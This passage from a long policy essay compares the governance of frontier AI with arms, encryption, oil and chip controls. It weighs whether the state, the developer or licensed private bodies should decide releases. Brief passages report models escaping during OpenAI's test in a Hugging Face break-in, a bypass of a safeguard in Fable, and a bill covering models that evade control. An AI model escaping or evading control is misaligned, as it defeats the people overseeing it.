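| Interpreting it | The NRC and the courts | The FAA and the courts | Mostly the company | The company, then the European Commission or a court |
| Judging compliance | The NRC and INPO's inspectors | The maker's authorised staff, supervised by the FAA | The company, with outside certifiers since 2005 | The company, with some outside testers, then the Commission or a court |
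| Amending it | The NRC for its rules, INPO for its standards | The FAA | The trade association for the codes, the company for its targets | The company for its framework, lawmakers for the duties |
| Punishing a breach | The NRC, by fines or closure, with pressure from insurers and other operators | The FAA, by fines or by grounding aircraft | The trade association, by expulsion | A Californian court or the Commission, by fines, but nobody for a purely voluntary promise |

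## Comparison with arms, encryption, oil and computer chips

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works mainly control how safely companies build and operate them. Governments also control who may buy some strategic products and what the buyers may do with them. A missile, for example, needs an export licence however reliable it is. The June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted buyers, although the government's stated reason was a flaw in a safeguard.

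### Arms makers and their main customer

Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government, so it has little reason to argue about how the military uses its aircraft. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, it also needs the government's approval for each foreign sale, and the buyer must promise not to pass the weapons on or use them for unapproved purposes. The president must notify Congress of large sales, usually 30 days ahead. Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale, but it has never stopped one this way. It passed three such resolutions in 2019, mainly over sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed them all.

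Arms makers sometimes stop supplying a product, but they rarely restrict how their own government may lawfully use what they sell it. Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. Google did not renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video after its staff protested in 2018.

Drug companies' restrictions on medicines used in executions are a better precedent for Anthropic's two limits. Starting in 2011, Lundbeck, Pfizer and other drug companies barred their distributors from selling certain medicines to American prisons for lethal injections, although executions were legal. Some states found other suppliers or changed their method of execution. The companies could afford to do this because prisons bought a tiny share of their drugs. Frontier developers resemble Pfizer more than Lockheed in this respect, because they also sell mostly to civilians.

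### Starlink in Ukraine

The closest military case is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine's armed forces came to depend on it after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Elon Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major escalation of the war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched the service off, but later corrected this to say that coverage near Crimea had never been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown over part of the front during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

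The Pentagon responded by buying more control. In June 2023 it confirmed that it had contracted SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine. SpaceX also created a military version, Starshield. According to Isaacson, the company sold or licensed Starshield on terms that let the US government decide how to use it.

This was much milder than the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, even though SpaceX could interfere with a live operation and Anthropic couldn't. One likely reason is that the Pentagon had no good substitute for Starlink, whereas OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic within hours. The cases also differ because SpaceX was refusing a foreign government. Musk said that American sanctions prevented him from providing service in Crimea without Washington's approval, and that he would have agreed if the US president had asked. If so, he was not claiming a veto over his own government's operations.

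### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to decrypt a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days.

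The government also tried to shape encryption at home. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave a way in for the police:

1. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, locked with the chip's own key.
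3. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves, unlock the call's key and listen.

Clipper was voluntary, but officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard. Few others wanted it, and foreign customers had reason to avoid a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could defeat the system. The receiving chip checked the block of data with only a 16-bit checksum, so a computer could try up to 65,536 fakes and find one that passed, typically in under an hour. The government had given up on Clipper by 1996.

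In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued over the export controls after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is speech and that the government can't require a licence to speak. A district judge agreed, as did an appeals panel in May 1999, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case with more judges. Before the rehearing, the government issued new rules in January 2000 that let people publish encryption source code online if they notified officials. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on his argument.

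The court defeats probably helped bring about the new rules, but the controls were failing anyway. A 1999 study at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. American companies were losing sales to them, online shopping needed strong encryption, and a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the rules. The controls also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the weak keys once made for export.

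### What recurs when a model is an export

The June 2026 dispute over Fable resembled the encryption dispute in several ways. Anthropic argued that rival models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws as Fable, much as software companies had pointed to foreign encryption. The government also changed course again before a court could settle the law, this time by lifting the controls on Fable.

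The speech argument may also return, though it fits some models better than others. Nobody can read a model's weights as an argument or an idea, the way people can read source code. President Clinton made a similar distinction in his 1996 order on encryption, saying that the government controlled the software for what it did and not for any information it conveyed. The current rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), still lists that order among its legal authorities. Harvard Law Review notes that the export regulations exempt widely disseminated software. This exemption seems to protect open-weight models better than Fable, since Anthropic's customers never receive the software. The Biden administration had planned an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded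 that rule in May 2025.

The main difference between encryption and closed AI models is how easily the government can enforce controls. Once someone had posted an encryption program abroad, officials could not retrieve it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so one government letter was enough to make Fable unavailable worldwide within hours. Export controls may therefore work much better on closed models than they did on encryption, but about as badly on open models.

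### Oil and the obsolescing bargain

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, describes the "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign company's position weakens after it invests. Before a company drills, nobody knows whether there is oil, and the host government needs its money and skills, so the company gets good terms. Once the oil is flowing, the risk has gone, the company can't move its wells, and local staff learn the work. The government then demands a larger share, and the company pays because leaving would cost it even more.

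Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. Over several decades the company had built up its business there, including the world's largest refinery at Abadan, and it had paid Iran less in royalties than it paid Britain in taxes. It couldn't move the refinery, but Western companies controlled the tankers and access to foreign customers, and they boycotted Iranian oil. Production fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952. After a coup backed by Britain and the United States, a consortium of Western companies began running the industry in 1954 and split the profits equally with Iran. Iran still formally owned the oil, but gained real control only in the 1970s.

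Data centres are partly sunk investments in Vernon's sense, because a company could take the chips away but not the building. The chips also lose much of their value within a few years. A host government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips and new models, probably from the companies it had just expropriated. Vernon thought companies kept their bargaining power longer when they had new technology to offer, as frontier developers do.

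The money spent training a model is sunk, but the weights are not tied to a place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in about 13 minutes. The weights also go out of date faster than the chips.

The timing of a release gives governments the kind of leverage Vernon described. Just before launch, a developer has spent the training money and earned nothing back, and every month of delay uses up part of the model's short commercial life. An official who asks for a delay then has more leverage than one who asked before training began. The developer regains bargaining power when it has a better model to offer, whereas an oil company remains vulnerable because it cannot move its well.

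### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

The US government has more experience controlling AI chips than AI models. In April 2025 it barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then reversed course after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump had started at 50%, that Huang had suggested 15%, and that Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

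Since January 2026 the export bureau has considered H200 sales case by case instead of normally refusing them. The main conditions are these:

- The chip must score below 21,000 on a measure of processing power, and its memory must move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The power score multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000.
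- Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- Exports must not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

A Taiwanese company makes the chips, and the testing rule requires them to pass through the United States. The government collects its 25% there as an import tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It probably uses this method because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export law forbids fees for licence applications.

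Charging a tariff on chip sales to China weakens the security argument for controlling them. A chip that would help the Chinese military will help it just as much after the US Treasury has taken a quarter of the price. Defenders of the tariff could argue that it discourages some sales, or that China will depend on American technology for longer if it can buy some American chips. The government could also charge developers for permission to export models, and a developer might then find it cheaper to pay than to fix a safeguard.

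Congress has struggled to oversee the sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed that Congress review chip sales to adversaries much as it reviews arms sales. In November 2026 he used a power in the export law to publish the licence records. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals took six months and included companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms. Nearly 580,000 of the chips were H200s.

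An American licence wasn't enough for the sales to go through, because China has its own import controls. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so the American government would receive roughly $600 million if the tariff applied to the full price. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume.

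### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. It paid for the 433.3 million shares, priced at $20.47 each, with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received. Under the terms Intel announced, the government gets no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with the board, with limited exceptions. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%.

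Court documents suggest that Intel had little choice. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that rejection would have consequences he couldn't predict. Intel's directors found the proposed terms unattractive but approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear a shareholder's challenge on 10 December 2026. The Justice Department argues that the law behind the grants allows the deal, according to *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (TechSpot, 2026), which valued the stake at close to $25 billion in late November.

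The government used its leverage over Intel to become an owner, though its stake gives it few formal rights. It also has a lot of influence over Nvidia, in which it owns no stake. Morales (2026), in *Lawsuit reveals Trump’s alleged strong-arming of Intel*, treats Huang's return as chief executive in November, soon after resigning, as another case of presidential meddling. Trump has also talked about taking a stake in Nvidia, and Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, thinks the company should take this literally.

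### Do strategic technologies always end up under state authority?

Some writers expect frontier AI to come under government control because other powerful technologies did. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that this has happened to "every dual-use technology that has altered the calculus of state power". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) more cautiously calls private AI development a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications.

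Whether Grogan is right depends on what "authority" means. States can restrict sales of a technology, decide how people use it, or own it, and they often have one of these powers without the others.

| Technology | Owner | State control of foreign sales | Who decides on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The state | Near-total | The state |
| Conventional arms (US) | Mostly private companies | Approval of each sale | The military that buys them |
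| Encryption (US) | Companies and volunteers | Light since 2000 | Users |
| Oil | State companies in most big exporters | Varies by country | Buyers |
| Advanced chips (US) | Private companies, with a state stake in Intel | Licences for some countries | Buyers, within licence terms |
| Frontier AI (US) | Private companies | Rare so far | Users, within company policy, law and contracts |

If authority only means some restriction on trade, the claim is nearly always true but not very informative, since even encryption still has export rules. If it means ownership or command over use, encryption and the integrated circuit are clear counterexamples. The US military bought almost all integrated circuits in 1962 but only about a third by 1968, and it never took over the industry. The US government kept ownership of the satellite navigation system GPS but gave up some control in 2000, when it switched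 off the deliberate error in the civilian signal. Lists of strategic technologies that states took over tend to omit these cases.

A government can also gain very strong control over companies without owning them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies. She notes that people disagree about whether such measures are feasible.

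Private companies developed frontier AI, whereas the US government built the first atomic bombs. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly over nuclear technology, and there was no established industry to object. To control AI in the same way, the government would have to take property and decisions away from companies that already have investors, customers and lobbyists. That makes a takeover harder, though not impossible if Congress authorised it.

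AI also has far more uses than most weapons. A ban on selling a missile affects a few governments, but the ban on foreign access to Fable also stopped people from using it for ordinary work. The more a country's economy relies on a model, the more a broad control hurts the country that imposes it. The government can avoid some of this harm by controlling only particular uses, such as cyberattacks, but it then needs the developer's help to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

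AI models are easy to copy, which limits how much control companies and governments have over them. Officials could hold up 600,000 chips in Hong Kong because the chips were physical objects, but neither the US government nor the developer can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. A government worried about this has a reason to act before release, or to control the chips needed for training instead.

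Finally, the state depends on a few AI suppliers that don't rely heavily on its business. The Pentagon also has few suppliers of fighter aircraft, but they need its orders to survive. Grogan argues that governments can escape this dependence by using open-weight models, because a supplier can't withdraw weights the government already holds or change the terms of their use. Using such a model would have avoided the argument over Claude's two limits. But open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, and the government would need someone to train the next version.

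## Who should have the last word on safety rules

States have taken over some strategic technologies and left others largely alone, so history doesn't settle who should decide whether a frontier model is safe enough. The state or the company could decide, or a law could divide the decision among several bodies. Giving the state the last word could mean letting it stop releases, which can make companies more cautious, or letting it compel companies to act, which could also be used to make them drop a safeguard. Most arguments for state authority support only the power to stop releases.

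### The case for the state

The argument for giving the state the last word is that a disaster would mainly hurt outsiders, companies gain from early release, and only a state can impose rules on every competitor. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have dealt with its developer, so they couldn't have refused the risk. Outsiders also lose when a useful model is delayed, for example if hospitals wait longer for a better diagnostic tool. Whoever sets the rules should weigh both losses, but the harm from delay doesn't justify leaving that decision to the company.

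The second premise is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that releasing a model three months early earns a company $1 billion but carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, half of what it gains by releasing early. Executives may care about more than profit, and OpenAI did hold back Astra for almost a month, but outsiders have no guarantee that the next executives will do the same.

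The third premise is weaker internationally, since an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. But it would bind most of the leading companies, and no company can bind its rivals.

Even if all three premises are true, the state might use its power badly, for example because officials may know too little. CAISI has a small budget, and in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) adds that agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress underfunds even popular tasks, such as enforcing export controls on chips. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues, however, that the government must do the checking at first because there is no developed market of private checkers. It recommends that developers advise on the rules but not write them. More money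 and staff would address much of Ball's objection, but Congress would have to provide them.

Secret standards are also a problem, because a company can't challenge a rule it hasn't read. A government could keep its test questions secret and still publish what the tests measure and what counts as failing, as schools do with exams. The White House hasn't done this with its early-access framework.

Officials could also use the power against critics. Judge Lin found that they had done this to Anthropic, though the D.C. Circuit disagreed. UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* raises doubts about the June export order because officials had access to the models during months of testing but acted only after the public launch. But Amazon's report also came after the launch, which would be an innocent explanation for the timing.

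Finally, the government itself may want AI released quickly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a widespread belief among policymakers that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this is a mistake even if the goal is to win, because the gap between leading American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead would be brief. If he is right about what policymakers believe, governments may rarely stop a release. An unused power to stop releases leaves the public no worse off, unless the law that creates it also cancels other protections, such as state laws.

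### The case for the company

Defenders of company control argue that developers know their models best, can change their rules quickly and can refuse an abusive state. The first claim is mostly true, because only the developer sees the whole training record and the failures during development. But a surgeon also knows more than the patient and still needs the patient's consent. The company also has a conflict of interest, since the executives who would have to call a model unsafe would lose the launch by doing so.

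Companies can change safety rules much faster than governments can. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He still wants binding rules under which unsafe releases "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The retreat from pledges to pause suggests that companies can also weaken their rules quickly, and that competition gives them a reason to.

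A company's power to refuse the government matters most when courts and legislatures have stopped restraining the executive. But in the Pentagon dispute, other suppliers accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. One company's refusal keeps that company out of a use it objects to without preventing the use.

Critics also object that nobody elected these executives. The same is true of the heads of drug companies, and customers who dislike a company's decisions can leave, but people who aren't customers don't have that option. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit that makes this objection more precise: whether the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it in practice. Members of the public can do none of these things when a company decides to release a model. An agency that follows published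 rules does better on this test, because people can go to court or vote, but an agency with secret rules does little better than the company.

Even OpenAI doesn't defend full company control. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), from BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programmes, defends a milder version of company control. In this version, companies give up some power to an independent industry body that sets standards and checks whether they meet them.

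### The case for dividing the decision

Supporters of divided authority point out that no single body has enough knowledge, speed and public accountability. They add that a law can separate the tasks, with legislators setting the aim, specialists testing the models and a court hearing appeals, so that each body can catch the others' mistakes.

The nuclear regulator arguably combines all three qualities, but even a well-funded AI agency would find this harder, because nuclear designs change slowly and an AI agency would have to keep competing with the labs for staff. Separating the tasks is also harder than it looks, because whoever designs the test largely determines the result. The law can reduce this problem by stating what a model must not be able to do and leaving only the measurement to specialists.

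The claim that the bodies would catch each other's mistakes is the most doubtful, because each may assume that another has done the work. Boeing and the aviation regulator both suggested that the 737 MAX had followed the rules. The law therefore needs a deadline and a default outcome if nobody acts in time. If the default is release, the company has the last word whenever officials are slow; otherwise, officials can stop a model by doing nothing.

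### How licensed private governance would work

Ball's proposal divides authority by having the government license private bodies to check developers:

1. A legislature creates a commission. The federal version would include officials with AI expertise and members appointed by Congress and the president.
2. The commission licenses several private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
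3. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer can choose a body and ask it for certification.
4. The body audits the developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate.
5. A certified developer gets a safe harbour (protection from lawsuits) for harm that users cause by misusing its models.
6. The commission reviews the private bodies periodically and can take away a negligent body's licence.

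The safe harbour is the reason to join. Suppose a criminal uses a model to defraud thousands of people and the victims sue the developer for negligence. An uncertified developer would have to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care, while a certified one could usually end the case by showing its certificate.

The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI would have had no protection over the Hugging Face break-in, because the models escaped during OpenAI's own test.

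Whether developers join depends on how much they fear lawsuits. If a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $200 million a year and certification costs $50 million, it saves $150 million by joining. If it expects claims of only $20 million, it loses $30 million by joining, unless the certificate helps its reputation enough to make up the difference. Ball thinks that benefit could be large, since corporate customers want reassurance. The strength of the incentive would depend on how often American courts hold developers responsible for what users do, which nobody yet knows.

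Under the safe harbour, victims lose a possible claim against the company best able to compensate them. Ball replies that nobody can sue the phone company over a fraudster's calls, and that only about half the money awarded in such lawsuits reaches victims. The phone analogy is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse, and Ball himself says that developers can often prevent misuse more effectively than the police. He is willing to limit the protection, for example to incidents causing less than $500 million in damage. Above that, a court might presume that the developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise.

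Companies could capture the private bodies in several ways. Developers might choose the most lenient one, just as banks could choose among the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Many of the bodies' experts would also come from frontier developers and might still own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell such investments, keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with that experience.

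His main defence against lax bodies is collective punishment. If a negligent body loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so a careful company has a reason to avoid a lax body. This works best when each body has a few clients. If one body certified every leading developer, the commission might hesitate to remove the whole industry's protection. The penalty would also usually come only after something had gone wrong, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

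Under Ball's scheme, nobody can stop a release. A reckless developer can stay out and risk being sued, so the scheme discourages carelessness but leaves the last word with the company.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from Congress

Both companies published proposals for federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff to do it. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, and they could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. OpenAI's proposal would therefore let elected governments write the rules but leave each release decision to the developer.

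Anthropic (2026) would go further. Its Advanced AI Framework offers legislators several ways to block or deter dangerous models, but an agency could act only if one of these things had happened:

- The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

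The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's.

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Rijo's *Draft bill tied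 to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that a court could halt a model for 45 days.

| Proposal | Who checks the model or developer | Who can stop a release | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | A licensed private body that the developer chooses | Nobody | States can adopt the scheme, though Ball prefers a federal one |
| OpenAI | CAISI, with outside auditors | Nobody | Overrides laws on the same risks |
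| Anthropic's June framework | Independent evaluators, and perhaps later an agency | An agency or a court | Overrides narrowly, and only if the federal law is very strong |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some laws |
| ARI | The government first, approved private bodies later | The government, under a set procedure | Overrides narrowly, and only if the federal law is strong |

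The June framework suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases. The draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, so evaluators who hope for repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that it reads as a victory for the company's business interests. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards, since a mistake could be irreversible. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that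 the bill's casualty threshold came from California law and that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. He also promised changes to the section on state laws.

The draft's test would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it injured nobody. It probably wouldn't have covered the bypass in Fable either, at least if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic said. But Cimino said the bill would leave the government's export controls in place. Officials who couldn't meet the test could then send another letter like the one in June, so the bill would protect against abuse less than it appears to.

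### The objection from regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend a regulator or its rules to serve their own interests. Ball points out that it needn't involve corruption, because officials who rely on companies' expertise tend to defer to them. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years (*Against AI regulatory capture*, The Alpena News, 2026). James Lewis, a former American diplomat, voiced the suspicion about Anthropic: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). Noah wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

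Critics accuse the companies of seeking rules strict enough to shut out rivals, and also of seeking rules too weak to restrain the companies themselves. The first charge fits Anthropic's framework poorly, because start-ups would be exempt. The framework covers only developers that train very large models and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. A medium-sized rival approaching those limits would have more reason to complain. The second charge is better supported, both by the leaked draft and by CSIS's finding that only state bills resembling industry practice became law.

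Erickson also accuses AI companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel" (The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). The bill that senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July is narrower. It would let labs share information about threats, according to Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). An agreement between labs to slow down would be closer to what Erickson fears.

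The companies don't always want the same thing. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months. Ball adds that lawyers, doctors and media companies could also capture a regulator by lobbying it to limit competition from AI. A selfish motive is a good reason to read a proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad.

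### A careful government and a vindictive one

Suppose a law lets officials stop any release they consider dangerous, without giving reasons. A careful government uses it on a model that would help terrorists make a virus. After an election, a vindictive government uses it on a harmless model because the company's chief executive criticised the president. Both orders are legal, and if the evidence is secret, the public can't tell them apart.

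Letting the company decide instead keeps a vindictive government from blocking a harmless model, but it also keeps a careful government from blocking a dangerous one. The vindictive government might still punish the company in other ways, such as cancelling its contracts.

A statute with stated tests distinguishes the two cases better, but it could also constrain the careful government. Under Anthropic's June framework, the vindictive government would need to show one of the four listed failures. It might claim the vaguest of them, that the company's evaluator was unqualified, but a court could reject the claim. If the careful government's spies discovered a danger that the evaluator had missed, the government might be unable to act on its own assessment. Legislators could add an emergency power that expires unless a court confirms it, but even a short halt ordered in bad faith could ruin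 a launch.

Under Ball's scheme, neither government can stop a release. The vindictive government could revoke the licence of the private body that certified its critic, but that would also hurt the body's other clients, possibly including the government's friends.

### A scrupulous company and a reckless one

A legal right to refuse any government demand about safety would protect both scrupulous and reckless companies. A scrupulous company could refuse to remove a safeguard that prevents officials from spying on the opposition, and a reckless one could refuse to delay releasing a model that gives detailed help with biological weapons. But if the state could override every refusal, it could also force the scrupulous company to remove the safeguard.

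A company that refuses a government order to weaken a safeguard is declining to help with something, while one that refuses an order to stop a release exposes other people to danger. A law could protect the first kind of refusal and override the second.

That distinction settles the clearest cases, but some refusals fit both descriptions. During a cyberattack on hospitals, a company might refuse to unlock its model's hacking abilities for government defenders because it fears that criminals would get them too. Refusing would leave patients in danger, but complying could endanger others. A court would need technical evidence to decide, and much of it would probably have to come from the company.

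The licensed private bodies would help only partly. They could refuse to certify the reckless company, which would then have no protection from lawsuits but could still release its model. The scrupulous company could keep its certificate as long as its safeguards met the published standard, and no official could take the certificate away directly. But the commission could threaten a body's licence, so the company's freedom to refuse would depend partly on how well the law protected that body from political pressure.
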